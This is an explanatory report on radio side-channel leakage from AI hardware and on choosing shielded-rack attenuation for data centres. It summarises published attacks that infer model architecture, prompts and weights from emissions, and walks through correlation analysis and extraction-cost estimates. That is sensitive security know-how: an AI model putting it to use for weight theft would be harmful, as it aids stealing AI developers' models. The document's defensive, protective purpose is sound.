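# Shielded racks for AI systems: attenuation standards and how to decide which systems need them

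## How computers leak radio signals and what a shielded rack does

A shielded rack is a metal server cabinet that keeps the radio signals of the computers inside it from reaching an eavesdropper. All computers emit these signals unintentionally, and some carry information about the data the machine is processing. Governments have shielded cipher machines and classified computers for decades. Companies that build advanced AI must now decide whether the machines holding their most valuable models need shielding too.

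### Why computers emit radio signals

A changing electric current produces a changing electromagnetic field, and part of that field travels outward as a radio wave. A radio transmitter does this on purpose with an antenna, but every wire and circuit-board track in a computer also acts as a small, rather poor antenna.

Processors and memory chips contain billions of transistors, which ideally draw current only when a circuit switches between 0 and 1. A clock, an electrical signal that alternates regularly between high and low, times each switch. In *The EM Side–Channel(s)* (2002), Agrawal, Archambeault and colleagues at IBM traced the radiation of chips to these switching currents. Many of the currents are short bursts with sharp edges, which spread their energy over a wide band of radio frequencies. The field around the chip varies with the data because the data determine which circuits switch.

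This direct radiation is faint and hard to separate from the machine's other emissions. Modulated signals are easier for an eavesdropper to use. An AM radio station transmits a steady wave, called the carrier, and varies, or modulates, its strength in step with the sound. A receiver tuned to the carrier recovers the sound from those changes. Something similar happens by accident inside a computer, where the clock signal can serve as the carrier. Circuits that sit close together affect one another electrically, so activity in one makes a nearby clock signal slightly stronger or weaker, or shifts its frequency. Agrawal and colleagues found that some of these modulated carriers travel substantially better than the direct radiation.

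Main memory, for example, runs on its own clock. When a program reads memory heavily, that clock drives a lot of switching, which produces a strong radio signal at the clock's frequency. The signal weakens when the program works from data already on the processor chip. For *FASE*, Callan, Zajić and Prvulovic (2015) wrote test programs that alternated between memory-heavy and memory-light work at a chosen rate, then searched the radio spectrum for signals that varied at that rate. With about 43,300 alternations a second, extra peaks appeared 43.3 kilohertz above and below a carrier near 1.02 megahertz, the pattern that amplitude modulation produces.

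The strongest signals Callan and colleagues found came from memory clocks, the periodic refreshing of memory contents, and voltage regulators, which supply each chip with steady power. A regulator typically switches between 200,000 and 500,000 times a second, and the strength of its signal varies with the power the chip draws. A distant listener can therefore roughly track the power used by the processor or the memory. The processor clocks in the machines they tested gave off only weak signals, which did not vary with the processor's activity.

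The leaked information may be coarse, such as how often a program uses memory, or very fine. Agrawal and colleagues ran a short repeating program on a smart card and found that its average speed was slightly lower when a single bit of the data was 1.

### How an eavesdropper receives the signals

The eavesdropper needs an antenna or probe, a receiver tuned to a useful carrier, a device that digitises the received signal, and a computer to analyse it. A *trace* is one recording of a device's emissions or power draw during one run of a computation. A single trace is usually noisy, so attackers often combine many traces of the same computation. The noise differs from run to run and tends to cancel, while the part of the signal that depends on the secret remains.

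Agrawal and colleagues tried to pick up signals at a distance from a server fitted with a commercial card that speeds up encryption. Carrier signals at multiples of the 33-megahertz clock used for the link between card and server transmitted compromising information as far as 40 feet (12 metres). With an antenna 15 feet away and the receiver tuned to 299 megahertz, the researchers could see three separate cryptographic operations in the recording. The equipment for such work has become easier to obtain. Markus Kuhn noted in *Eavesdropping attacks on computer displays* that the signal-processing hardware needed to read a modern screen from its emissions was now within reach of amateurs, not just well-funded spies.

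Engineers distinguish two regions around a source. In the *near field*, close to it, the electric and magnetic fields behave separately. In the *far field*, further out, they travel together as a wave. An attacker in the near field holds a small probe next to the chip, whereas one in the far field can use an ordinary directional antenna. Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026), in *Kraken*, a study of emissions from AI hardware, give a common formula for the boundary:

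R = 2D² / λ

Here R is the distance from the source, D the source's largest dimension and λ (lambda) the wavelength. For a circuit board 30 centimetres across that radiates at 1 gigahertz, where the wavelength is also 30 centimetres, the far field begins about 60 centimetres from the board.

The formula works for sources about as large as the wavelength or larger. For smaller sources, the extent of the near field depends on the wavelength, and Agrawal and colleagues treat anything within one wavelength as near field. At 300 kilohertz, a typical frequency for a voltage regulator, the wavelength is a kilometre, so an eavesdropper across the street would still be in the near field. This matters for shielding because thin metal weakens low-frequency magnetic fields much less than it weakens radio waves.

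Signals can also leave a building along metal. Emissions induce faint currents in power cables, telephone lines and water pipes, which carry the signals further than they would travel through the air. *TEMPEST*, an internal history that the US National Security Agency (NSA) declassified in 2007, reports that signals could be picked up half a mile or more away through the air in some cases, and possibly more than a mile away along conductors. Those figures describe electromechanical equipment from the mid-twentieth century and are not estimates for modern servers.

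### The terms and where they come from

A *side channel* is a physical by-product of computation, such as radio emission or power draw, from which someone can infer a secret. The glossary of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) also counts a program's running time as a side channel. *Compromising emanations* are a narrower category, which NIST's glossary defines as unintentional signals that would disclose the information in a piece of equipment if someone intercepted and analysed them. A hum that shows only that a server is switched on would not qualify.

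*TEMPEST* is the US and NATO name for the study and control of compromising emanations. Its history begins during the Second World War, when a researcher at Bell Labs, the research arm of the American telephone company, was testing a machine that encrypted teletype messages. He noticed that an oscilloscope in a distant part of the laboratory showed a spike each time the machine stepped, and he could read the unencrypted message from the spikes. The Army's Signal Corps doubted that this mattered outside a laboratory, so Bell's engineers moved into a building in New York about 80 feet from an Army cipher centre and recorded its signals for an hour. Three or four hours later, they had recovered about 75% of the text.

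Bell then built a version of the machine with shielding and filters. The Signal Corps turned it down because the enclosure trapped heat, made maintenance extremely difficult and limited access to the controls. These are still concerns with shielded cabinets. Commanders were advised instead to control a zone about 100 feet in diameter around their equipment. The problem was then largely forgotten until the CIA rediscovered it in 1951.

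Much of the subject is still secret. Jaikaran and Benson (2026) had to rely on unclassified and declassified government documents and on academic papers for *Background on TEMPEST*, a Congressional Research Service memorandum prepared for Senator Ron Wyden. Most emission limits and test procedures remain classified, according to the engineering association IEEE's *Tempest / Data Security* overview, and the NSA's own history still has long blanks under headings such as "Seismics" and "Flooding". The limits are presumably secret because an adversary could learn from them how faint a signal the NSA considers readable. Commercial buyers of shielding therefore work without the threat data that government engineers can use.

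### Measuring attenuation in decibels

*Attenuation* is how much an enclosure weakens a signal that passes through it. Engineers also call it shielding effectiveness, and they state it in decibels (dB). The decibel is a logarithmic ratio. If P₁ and E₁ are the power and field strength that a receiver would pick up without the enclosure, and P₂ and E₂ the values with it, then:

attenuation in dB = 10 log₁₀(P₁/P₂) = 20 log₁₀(E₁/E₂)

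The two expressions agree because power is proportional to the square of field strength. Every 10 dB is a factor of ten in power, and every 20 dB is a factor of ten in field strength.

| Attenuation | Power falls by a factor of | Field strength falls by a factor of |
|---|---|---|
| 20 dB | 100 | 10 |
| 40 dB | 10,000 | 100 |
| 60 dB | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 80 dB | 100,000,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 dB | 10,000,000,000 | 100,000 |

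Because decibels are logarithmic, a 100 dB enclosure lets through only one hundredth of the power that an 80 dB enclosure does. The attenuation of successive barriers adds approximately, so a 60 dB rack behind a wall that provides 20 dB gives about 80 dB in total.

In open space and in the far field, field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so each 20 dB of attenuation cuts a given receiver's range to roughly a tenth. A signal that the receiver could read at 1,000 metres without shielding would be readable only to about 10 metres after 40 dB of attenuation. The decibel figure describes only the enclosure, and how much attenuation is enough depends on the strength of the original signal, the eavesdropper's position and the quality of the receiver.

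### What a shielded rack consists of

Sheet metal weakens a radio wave by reflecting part of it and absorbing part of the rest. A sealed metal box would be an excellent shield, but a computer inside it would overheat and could not communicate. Air, power and data therefore have to pass through the metal, at points called *penetrations*. Most of the skill in building a shielded rack goes into the penetrations and the doors.

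The rack's body is a continuous skin of steel or aluminium, with seams tight enough for current to flow freely across them. A long, thin gap can leak badly, even if its area is tiny, because it interrupts those currents. Doors are an obvious place for such gaps, so the maker lines the frame with gaskets, springy conductive strips that keep the door in electrical contact with the frame all the way round.

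Cooling air passes through honeycomb panels, whose cells are narrow metal tubes. Air flows through the tubes, but radio waves much longer than a tube's width die away inside. Optical fibre can pass through the rack's skin in a similar tube. It doesn't conduct electricity, so it won't carry radio signals out as long as the cable contains no metal. Power cables are conductors, so they pass through filters that let low-frequency mains current through and block the much higher frequencies that might carry information.

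One purchaser's specification for a shielded rack, posted on the public tender website BidNet Direct, calls for non-removable side panels, door gaskets that staff can replace on site, and honeycomb vents at least 0.625 inches (16 millimetres) thick at the top and bottom. It also requires two entry points for filtered power, tubes for 20 fibre cables, and twelve filtered connections for copper network cables. Each copper connection needs its own filter because it is a conductor through the shield.

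The manufacturer ETS-Lindgren (2026) advertises a steel shielded rack with up to 80 dB of attenuation and room for 40 units of equipment (a unit is 1.75 inches of height). Its aluminium model, the *5260 SRE (Shielded Rack Enclosure)*, holds 42 units and offers up to 100 dB at frequencies up to 10 gigahertz. Both attenuation figures are maximums. Attenuation varies with frequency, and one badly fitted cable can remove much of it.

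### Ordinary cabinets, shielded rooms and shielded buildings

An ordinary server cabinet is a metal box and may weaken some signals a little, but manufacturers design it for airflow and easy access. It often has perforated doors, open cable slots and painted panels that make poor electrical contact. In *Red/Black Engineering-Installation Guidelines* (1987), a handbook for installing equipment that processes classified information, the US Department of Defense accepted equipment cabinets as a way to contain emanations under certain conditions: equipment should touch the cabinet metal to metal, blank panels should close every unused space, and staff should be warned that opening the door may create a hazard.

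A shielded room is built the same way but is large enough for people to enter. The Department of Defense recommended shielded rooms where operators need ready access to multiple pieces of equipment. They need shielding on all six sides, including the floor and ceiling, unlike the foil-lined rooms in many secure government facilities. In Compliance Magazine's *SCIF and Radio Frequency Secured Facility Design* explains that the standard construction for those facilities, foil between layers of drywall, will not reach 100 dB of attenuation at 10 gigahertz.

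Shielding can also cover a whole building. The Department of Defense put typical attenuation at 100 dB or better in new construction and about 60 dB in a retrofit, a ten-thousandfold difference in the power that escapes. It warned that shielding a whole facility may be expensive and unnecessary. If the owner controls enough land around the equipment, an eavesdropper may never get close enough for shielding to matter. A rack is the smallest of these enclosures and the easiest to add later, but it protects only the equipment inside it while the door is shut.

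### The decision for AI systems

A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. The largest models have billions to trillions of them. Anyone who obtains a working copy of the weights can run the model without paying to train it. In *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026), the Foundation for American Innovation describes an unprecedented concentration of value in the data centres that train frontier models, and expects capable states to be among the attackers.

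A data centre already provides some protection against interception. Jaikaran and Benson point out that its many computers mask one another's signals by running at the same time, and that operators keep outsiders at a distance. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), which is meant to defend against the most capable state attackers, still calls for shielded racks around machines that process protected models. The racks would be built to the NSA's *Specification for Shielded Enclosures* (1994), known as NSA 94-106, but the draft leaves open whether they need the full attenuation in that specification or a reduced level. An operator must decide whether its AI machines need such racks and, if so, how many decibels of attenuation to require.

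## Assess what an attacker can learn from an AI system's emissions

The case for a shielded rack depends on what an eavesdropper could learn without one. Emissions might reveal a model's *architecture*, meaning the number, type and size of its layers. They might also reveal its *inputs and outputs*, such as a user's prompt and the reply, or its *weights*, which are the main reason to steal a frontier model.

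Researchers have extracted some information about architecture, weights, and prompts and replies from small computers and consumer hardware, with very different amounts of effort. An attacker can learn a model's architecture from several metres away, and a recording of a fraction of a second can be enough. Researchers have recovered fragments of prompts and replies with a probe held against a hobbyist's computer. Extracting weights has taken thousands to millions of recordings, almost always with a probe at the chip.

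### Architecture, from across a room

A neural network processes data layer by layer, and each type of layer uses the processor and memory differently. Most AI models run on graphics processing units (GPUs). As a GPU moves from one layer to the next, its memory traffic changes, which changes the strength of the radio signals that the traffic modulates. A receiver several metres away can pick up these changes.

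In *Peering Inside the Black-Box*, presented at a security conference in February 2026, Xiao, Feng and colleagues used this effect to build an attack called ModelSpy. They targeted five consumer GPU models and listened at 5 gigahertz, well within the frequency range that makers of shielded racks advertise. They created 2,820 different networks with 2 to 152 layers, trained a recognition system on 2,560 of them, and tested it on the other 260.

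Most of the training data were logs of memory activity, which the researchers collected for 2,300 networks with a software tool on their own machine. They used logs because memory activity rises and falls with the radio signal and is much easier to record. They then needed radio recordings of only 260 more networks to finish the training. An attacker could do all this in private before going near a target.

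From one metre, the system identified the type of layer correctly for 97.6% of the recording. It also correctly estimated 94.0% of the layers' settings, or hyperparameters, which include a layer's width and the size of its filters. The researchers tested longer distances with only one GPU model, the RTX 3060 Ti, and 100 unfamiliar networks. At five metres, the system got 81.7% of the settings right. At seven metres, it identified the layer type correctly for only 42.3% of the recording.

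A concrete wall reduced accuracy on the settings only slightly, from 88.4% to 85.7%. The receiver fitted in a backpack, and recording a network took 0.12 seconds on average. In a preliminary test with a dish antenna, the attack worked from more than 10 metres away.

The reconstructions contained mistakes. For ResNet-101, an image-recognition network with about a hundred layers, correcting the inferred sequence of layers would have taken edits equal to about a fifth of its length. Even so, when Xiao and colleagues rebuilt four networks from their emissions and trained the copies on the original data, the copies came within one percentage point of the originals' accuracy.

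The attack can recognise only the kinds of layer that appeared in its training data. When the researchers trained it on one generation of GPU and tested it on another, its average accuracy on layer types fell to 70.5%. A busy Wi-Fi access point one metre from the target reduced its accuracy by about eight percentage points.

Before ModelSpy, an attack published in 2022 inferred the number and types of a network's layers from several metres away. *TPUXtract* (2024) used a probe close to a Google Edge TPU, a small AI accelerator, to recover the layer settings of the network running on it.

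A stolen architecture is not enough to run the model, but it helps with other attacks. Xiao and colleagues used their reconstructions to design images to fool the original network, and these succeeded about 23 percentage points more often than images designed with a mixture of standard networks. An attacker who wants the weights also needs the architecture first, because the methods for extracting weights depend on knowing which calculations the chip performs and in what order.

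### Prompts and replies, from a probe at the board

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Before each token, it condenses the text so far into a long list of numbers called the hidden state. It then multiplies the hidden state by a large table to score every token in its vocabulary. The radio emissions during that multiplication depend on the hidden state, and therefore on both the next token and the text before it.

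In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded emissions from a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a bank card. It was running Llama 3.2 1B, an openly available language model with about a billion weights. They placed a probe on the underside of the circuit board, directly beneath the processor, and recorded the model writing each of 50 words related to health and privacy, such as "cancer" and "depression". They then trained a classifier on 84,524 recordings. From a single new recording, the classifier identified the right word 97.2% of the time.

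Arbitrary text was much harder to recover. For words absent from the training data, a second system ranked all 128,256 tokens in the model's vocabulary by how well they fitted the trace. The correct token was among the top 100 for 67% of the traces, but never in the top five. Alhalawani and colleagues also reconstructed prompts, recovering the key word in 88.7% of 1,024 tests. However, every prompt in their examples asked the model to repeat a two-word phrase containing the key word, which is a much simpler target than a private conversation.

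The researchers also made the attack easier by fixing the processor's clock speed and using an electrical signal from the board to line up the traces. They left GPUs, which run faster and do far more at once, to future work.

A user may send a prompt only once, so an attacker trying to recover it may have only one trace. An attacker who wants the weights can record a new trace with every reply, because the weights of a model in service stay the same for weeks or months.

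### How correlation analysis recovers a weight

The usual way to extract weights is *correlation analysis*, which cryptographers developed to recover secret keys. The attacker knows the input to a calculation and wants to find the weight that the chip multiplies it by. For each possible weight, the attacker predicts how strong the emissions would be and compares the predictions with the recordings. The attacker then keeps the weight whose predictions fit best.

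The predictions rely on the fact that a chip draws more current when more bits flip between 0 and 1. Bits flip when a new number replaces the old one in a register, a small store on the chip that holds one number in binary. Suppose a register holds zero, and the chip writes into it the product of a known input and a secret weight. The table shows how many bits would flip for two guesses at the weight.

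| Known input | Bits flipped if the weight is 1 | Bits flipped if the weight is 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 (result 101) | 4 (result 1111) |
| 8 | 1 (result 1000) | 2 (result 11000) |
| 11 | 3 (result 1011) | 2 (result 100001) |

If the emission is strongest for input 11 and weakest for input 8, the weight is more likely to be 1 than 3. In practice, three noisy recordings would be weak evidence, but with many thousands, the correct guess stands out.

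The attacker measures the fit with the correlation coefficient:

r = Σ(hᵢ − h̄)(tᵢ − t̄) / √[Σ(hᵢ − h̄)² × Σ(tᵢ − t̄)²]

Here hᵢ is the predicted number of flipped bits for trace i, tᵢ is the recorded signal strength at the relevant moment, and h̄ and t̄ are their averages. A value near 0 means the prediction is unrelated to the recording, and a value further from 0 means a better fit. Researchers report the result as a rank, which is the number of wrong candidate weights that fitted better than the correct one. Rank 0 means the correct weight fitted best.

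The method is powerful because the attacker can often work on one weight at a time. A network adds up the products of many weights and inputs, and the chip builds that total in steps:

sⱼ = sⱼ₋₁ + wⱼxⱼ

Once the attacker knows the running total sⱼ₋₁ and the input xⱼ, the only unknown in the next total is the weight wⱼ. An 8-bit weight has 256 possible values, so guessing 288 weights one at a time takes 288 × 256 guesses, or about 74,000. Guessing all 288 together would take 256²⁸⁸ guesses, more than any computer could try.

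### Weights recovered with a probe at the chip

Horvath, Chmielewski and colleagues were the first to extract weights from a GPU through its physical emissions (*BarraCUDA*, 2023; USENIX Security conference, 2025). They attacked a version of the image-recognition network EfficientNet running on two Nvidia Jetson modules, which are small computers for products such as cameras and drones. To get a probe close enough, they removed the heatsinks and cooled the chips with an external fan.

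The researchers recovered 9,564 parameters from the network's first two layers on the older Jetson Nano after ten days of recording. These parameters include both weights and biases, which are constants that a layer adds to its totals. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026), a survey, reports about 15 million traces, while the researchers give an upper bound of 20 million. They recovered 316 first-layer weights from the newer Jetson Orin Nano, using at most 3 million traces and a day of recording.

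Horvath and colleagues stopped there on the Orin Nano because each step in the second layer combines four 8-bit weights, so an attacker must guess all four together. That raises the number of candidates from 256 to about 4.3 billion. Extracting the whole network was beyond the team's computing resources, but they judged that a well-funded company or state could manage it.

Large AI models do most of their arithmetic on Tensor Cores, circuits inside a GPU that multiply whole blocks of numbers at once. *BarraCUDA* did not cover them. In *Kraken*, Horvath and colleagues attacked the Tensor Cores of a Jetson Orin Nano running a small two-layer network and recovered all 288 weights of the first layer.

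They also needed far fewer traces, because they used more of the information in each one. A GPU runs its calculations in groups of 32 threads, and many threads in a group multiply the same weight by different inputs at once. The new attack added up the predicted emissions of all the threads that used the target weight, whereas the earlier attack had predicted the emission of a single thread. The paper gives the average requirement as 300,000 traces in one sentence and 100,000 in the next. The researchers needed about 10,000 traces in their best example, when they also combined data from three moments at which the chip used the same weight.

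The effort an attack requires is falling, which is a reason not to treat current trace counts as a safety margin. Still, two conditions made this attack much easier. The Orin Nano's silicon is exposed, and the researchers chose the inputs, setting three of every four to zero so that each result depended on one weight.

A shielded rack would do little against this kind of attack, because someone who can open a server, remove its heatsink and leave a probe on the chip is already inside the shield. For this case, Horvath and colleagues recommend changing the computation, such as by performing the multiplications in a random order or mixing random numbers into them. Nvidia responded to *BarraCUDA* by recommending that customers follow its guidance on preventing physical access.

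### Weight leakage at 25 and 100 centimetres

The second half of *Kraken* matters more for shielding, because the antenna was outside the computer. The target was an Nvidia RTX 4090, a powerful consumer GPU, running Llama 3.2 1B. Horvath and colleagues placed the antenna 25 centimetres from the chip with the computer's glass panel removed, and then 100 centimetres away with glass in between. They tuned the receiver to the GPU's clock frequency, 2,565 megahertz.

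They first used a standard statistical test to check whether the signal depended on the weights at all. They compared recordings made with a chosen weight fixed to recordings made with that weight changed at random, and looked for moments when the two sets differed by more than chance would explain. At 25 centimetres, with 300,000 recordings, the test detected the influence of a single weight in the model's first layer.

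A positive result in that test shows that information escapes, but it doesn't reveal the weight's value or show that anyone could work it out. The researchers controlled the model and could change its weights, which an eavesdropper cannot do.

They then tried to recover weights from 100 centimetres away, through the glass. The GPU adds up eight products at a time, and the researchers assumed the attacker already knew seven of the eight weights. That left 5,106 plausible values for the last one. They recorded 2 million traces, 500 for each of 4,000 inputs, and tried to recover one weight in each of three matrices in the first layer.

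The attack identified one of the three weights outright, placing its correct value at rank 0, the top position. It placed the correct values of the other two at ranks 4 and 11. Those results are still evidence of leakage, since a random ordering would put the correct value in the top 12 only about once in 425 attempts. At 25 centimetres without glass, the attack gave better results with half as many traces.

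An eavesdropper could learn coarser facts from the same recordings with much less work. Each token the model generated appeared as a distinct block in the signal, so they could count the tokens in a reply. Larger batches of requests took visibly longer.

Horvath and colleagues describe the far-field attack as a proof of concept that is not yet practical. They add that metal shielding would solve the problem at a distance without changing the computation. However, they did not test a shielded GPU, and an enclosure only weakens a signal, so an attacker could make up some of the loss by collecting more traces. The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that weight-dependent signals leave a consumer GPU and are already hard to use one metre away.

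### From one weight to a trillion

Stealing a model requires far more than recovering one weight. Figures in *Kraken* allow a rough estimate of the work needed for each weight. Llama's weights are 16-bit numbers, but those in the first layer lie within a limited range, which leaves 5,106 possible values, or about 12 bits. An attacker who does not know the other seven weights must also guess their combined contribution to the total, which adds at most 32 bits. Each weight therefore requires a search of up to 44 bits, or about 18 trillion guesses.

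For a model with a trillion weights, the total is:

2⁴⁴ × 10¹² ≈ 1.8 × 10²⁵ guesses

The attacker must compare every guess with the recordings. If 4,000 averaged traces were enough for each weight, as in the test at 100 centimetres, and each comparison took one operation per trace, the search would need about 7 × 10²⁸ operations. A supercomputer performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would take about 2,200 years to finish.

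A small fine-tuning adapter is a much easier target. Many developers adapt an openly available model with a technique called LoRA, which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains two thin matrices alongside each large one. In Llama 3.2 1B, one large matrix measures 2,048 by 2,048 and holds about 4.2 million weights. A LoRA adapter of rank 8 (a common setting for how thin the matrices are) adds 8 × (2,048 + 2,048) = 32,768 weights to it, or about 524,000 across the model's 16 layers. On the same assumptions, the supercomputer would finish the search in about ten hours.

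| Target | Weights | Guesses at 44 bits each | Time at 10¹⁸ operations a second |
|---|---|---|---|
| LoRA adapter, one matrix in each of 16 layers | 524,288 | 9 × 10¹⁸ | 10 hours |
| Frontier model | 1 trillion | 1.8 × 10²⁵ | 2,200 years |

An adapter is useful only to someone who already has the model it modifies, so the shortcut threatens companies that fine-tune open models. For a company that trains its own model and keeps it secret, the relevant risk is the one in the bottom row of the table.

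Neither row is a forecast. Nearly all the work comes from the 32 bits of uncertainty about the neighbouring weights. If an attacker found a way to remove that uncertainty, only the 5,106 values would remain, and the same supercomputer could search through a trillion weights in about 20 seconds. The model's size is therefore a weaker defence than it appears from the 2,200-year figure.

Getting the measurements is the bigger obstacle. The 44-bit search works only if the attacker can vary one input while holding the others constant. In a language model, each token always enters the first layer as the same list of numbers, so the attacker can't vary those numbers one at a time by choosing prompts. Horvath and colleagues suggest that an attacker might have to interfere with the chip physically, for example with a laser, but doubt this would be practical. The alternative is to target individual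 multiplications inside the Tensor Cores, whose exact workings are not public.

Adnan Siraj Rakin, who studies these attacks at Binghamton University, reached a similar view in *Spilling the Neural Tea* (2026), a post on the blog Computer Architecture Today. He wrote that no existing side channel can recover a large language model's weights scalably and predictably. He considers complete recovery too ambitious a goal even for smaller vision models.

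Rakin argues that attackers should aim for a model that behaves like the original on the inputs they care about, which is easier than recovering an exact copy. Side channels could supply coarse facts, such as how many weights are zero, whether a weight is positive or negative, and how many bits each one uses. The attacker would then train a substitute model starting from those facts. This would require suitable training data, which Rakin concedes an attacker may not have. Researchers don't yet know how much the coarse facts would help, so the difficulty of full recovery doesn't show that smaller leaks are harmless.

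### How far the results carry to a data centre

The experiments involved one device at a time, usually a small one and often with its cover off.

| Work | Target | Distance | Traces | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xiao and colleagues | Consumer GPUs | Up to 7 m, and through walls | One short recording per network | Architecture, with 81.7% of layer settings correct at 5 m |
| Alhalawani and colleagues | Raspberry Pi 5 | Probe at the board | 84,524 for training, then one per word | One of 50 known words, 97.2% correct |
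| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Nano | Probe beside the chip | Up to 20 million | 9,564 parameters |
| *BarraCUDA* | Jetson Orin Nano | Probe beside the chip | Up to 3 million | 316 weights |
| *Kraken* | Jetson Orin Nano | Probe at the chip | 100,000 to 300,000 on average | 288 weights |
| *Kraken* | RTX 4090 | 100 cm, through glass | 2 million | One of three weights, with seven neighbours known |

A frontier model is too large for one GPU, so operators split it across several, and each GPU would emit the pattern of only its own share. Many similar GPUs also run nearby. Xiao and colleagues suggest that an attacker could separate the sources with several antennas, but they left this to future work. In *BarraCUDA*, Horvath and colleagues expect that attacking a large GPU at the chip would require several probes and that the cost would rise with the number of processing blocks. The Jetson Nano has one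 such block, the Orin Nano has eight, and data-centre GPUs have many more.

Operators also process requests from many users in one batch. Batching did not stop the published attacks. In *BarraCUDA*, a batch of 16 raised the number of traces needed on the Orin Nano from about 300,000 to 500,000. In *Kraken*, weight-related signals were still detectable with a batch of 128. But *Kraken* filled each batch with copies of the same input, so every item contributed to the same pattern. In a commercial service, the other requests would come from other users and add noise to the attacker's measurements.

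Correlation analysis fails if the attacker doesn't know the inputs. A paying customer knows their own prompts, but would still have to work out which of thousands of machines was handling them and when. If an operator runs a model only for its own staff, outsiders have no prompts of their own to use.

Collecting enough traces is less of a barrier. Each token a model generates requires one pass through all its weights. If a machine makes 50 passes a second, an eavesdropper could record more than 4 million traces a day, provided the receiver stayed in place.

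All of these experiments recorded finished models in use, not models in training. Training changes the weights at every step, so an attacker could not average many traces of the same weight. The published methods therefore threaten machines that serve a finished model more than machines that train one. Emissions during training could still reveal the model's architecture.

The largest unknown is how much a server's ordinary metal chassis and cabinet would weaken the signals. The *Kraken* signals passed through air or glass, and the walls in the ModelSpy tests were wood, concrete and glass, none of which blocks radio waves as well as metal does. The chassis and cabinet might weaken the signals enough to defeat both attacks, or might let most of them out.

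Two studies used hardware closer to what data centres use, though neither measured radio emissions from AI chips. *Energon* (2025) recorded the power draw of an Nvidia A40, a data-centre GPU, while it ran different language models. Each model had a distinct power pattern that depended on its number of layers and other aspects of its design. Since the radio signals from voltage regulators vary with power draw, a receiver might pick up similar patterns.

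Sen Gupta (2023) studied the electrical interference that servers send back into their power supply. By measuring voltage at a single point, the method estimated the power use of each of ten ordinary servers on a shared cable, with an average error of less than about 7%. This weakens Jaikaran and Benson's argument that many computers running together mask one another, at least for something as simple as power use. The result doesn't show that an attacker could recover model weights, which are far finer detail, or tell machines apart in a full data centre.

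Searches in December 2026 found no published radio measurements of data-centre GPUs or complete AI racks, so operators have no public figure for the signal strength at the source, which they need to decide how much attenuation to buy. An operator could measure it on its own hardware by loading a test model, changing one weight at random between runs, and repeating the statistical test from *Kraken* at increasing distances, with the chassis closed and neighbouring machines running. A negative result would apply only to that receiver and that number of traces, but it would be better evidence about the operator's own racks than any experiment on a Jetson.

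## Compare interception with other ways to steal a model

A shielded rack helps prevent radio interception, but most other ways to steal a model, such as using a stolen password or bribing an engineer, don't involve radio signals. The value of a rack therefore depends on how many of these other methods the operator has already blocked.

### RAND's attackers and security levels

*Securing AI Model Weights*, a report by the US research organisation RAND (2024), is the source of the five-level scheme behind the SL5 draft. It draws on interviews with 32 experts from AI companies, government and the security industry, and lists 38 *attack vectors*, techniques that bring an attacker closer to a model's weights. Radio interception is only part of one vector, side-channel attacks, which also covers sound, light and power draw.

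RAND divides attackers into five classes by the resources they can put into one operation, and defines a security level to stop each class. The table includes the experts' rough scores for three techniques that need no radio equipment. A score of 1 means up to a 20% chance of success, and 5 means more than 80%. The scores are for attacks on an average technology company with basic security. An attack counts as a success if it gets the attacker closer to the weights, even if it doesn't steal them.

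| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Tricking staff | Bribery | Finding a less secure copy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, $1,000 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| SL2 | Professional opportunists | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten people, several months, $1 million | 5 | 4 | 3 |
| SL4 | Leading state agencies, in standard operations | 100 people, a year, $10 million | 5 | 4 | 5 |
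| SL5 | The most capable states, in top-priority operations | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | 5 | 5 | 5 |

Even an amateur has about a 50% chance of tricking an employee into giving away some useful access. The experts disagreed far more about side-channel attacks.

RAND generally placed each protection at the lowest security level whose attackers could plausibly carry out the attack it guards against. It first recommends protection against emissions at SL4, in the form of simple precautions such as keeping machines away from windows, untrusted devices and thin walls shared with outsiders. At SL5, it recommends protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most sensitive intelligence. This implies that emissions are mainly a concern for operators who expect a state to attack them. Less capable attackers probably lack the skill more than the money, since RAND cites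 researchers who used $3,000 of equipment to extract decryption keys from outside a room.

### What the other routes yield

Network intrusion can yield the whole model at once. A trillion 16-bit weights fill 2 terabytes, which a 10-gigabit connection can carry in about 27 minutes. By the previous section's estimate, recovering that many weights from emissions would take 2,200 years of supercomputer time, even if the attacker already had the measurements. RAND also warns that backups, research copies and leftover files from training may be less secure than the main copy or forgotten altogether.

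Insiders may already have the access that an outside attacker would have to gain. Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) extended RAND's scheme from weights to the techniques and know-how behind a model in *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*. The experts at their workshop consistently named human intelligence, such as recruiting or deceiving staff, as the most important threat. That result partly reflects the study's focus on techniques and know-how, which people can reveal in conversation, unlike a file of weights. Only one of the 20 participants had expertise in radio attacks, compared with three in human intelligence.

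Attackers can also tamper with equipment before it reaches the site. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, a report by the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), warns that attackers could plant hidden access in cables, cooling equipment or power systems. IAPS consulted 21 experts on cyber and hardware security for the report. A shielded rack and its filters and fans would also need to be inspected on delivery.

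Some side-channel attacks need only software, so the attacker doesn't have to go near the building. A program on a shared machine may be able to infer secrets from how long operations take or how much power they use. RAND therefore recommends, at SL5, that computing time not depend on the values of the weights.

Anyone with a customer account can query a model's public interface. Researchers have used this access to extract one part of several OpenAI models, the table that converts tokens into lists of numbers. RAND's experts disagreed on whether an attacker could extract a whole model this way, with answers ranging from "very easy" to "obviously infeasible". A customer can also approximate the model without obtaining its weights by training a new model to imitate its replies, a technique called distillation.

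| Route | What it can yield | Access the attacker needs | Effect of a shielded rack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network intrusion | Complete weights, keys, code | A network connection and a software flaw or stolen login | None |
| Insiders | Whatever the person can reach or remember | A job, or influence over someone who has one | Almost none |
| Supply-chain tampering | Hidden access to machines or software | A supplier, a shipment or shared code | Only if the altered part transmits by radio |
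| Tapping memory or the links between chips | Weights or keys | Hands on the server | Only the delay from a locked door |
| Timing or power readings by software | Keys, facts about the model's design | A program on the same or a connected machine | None |
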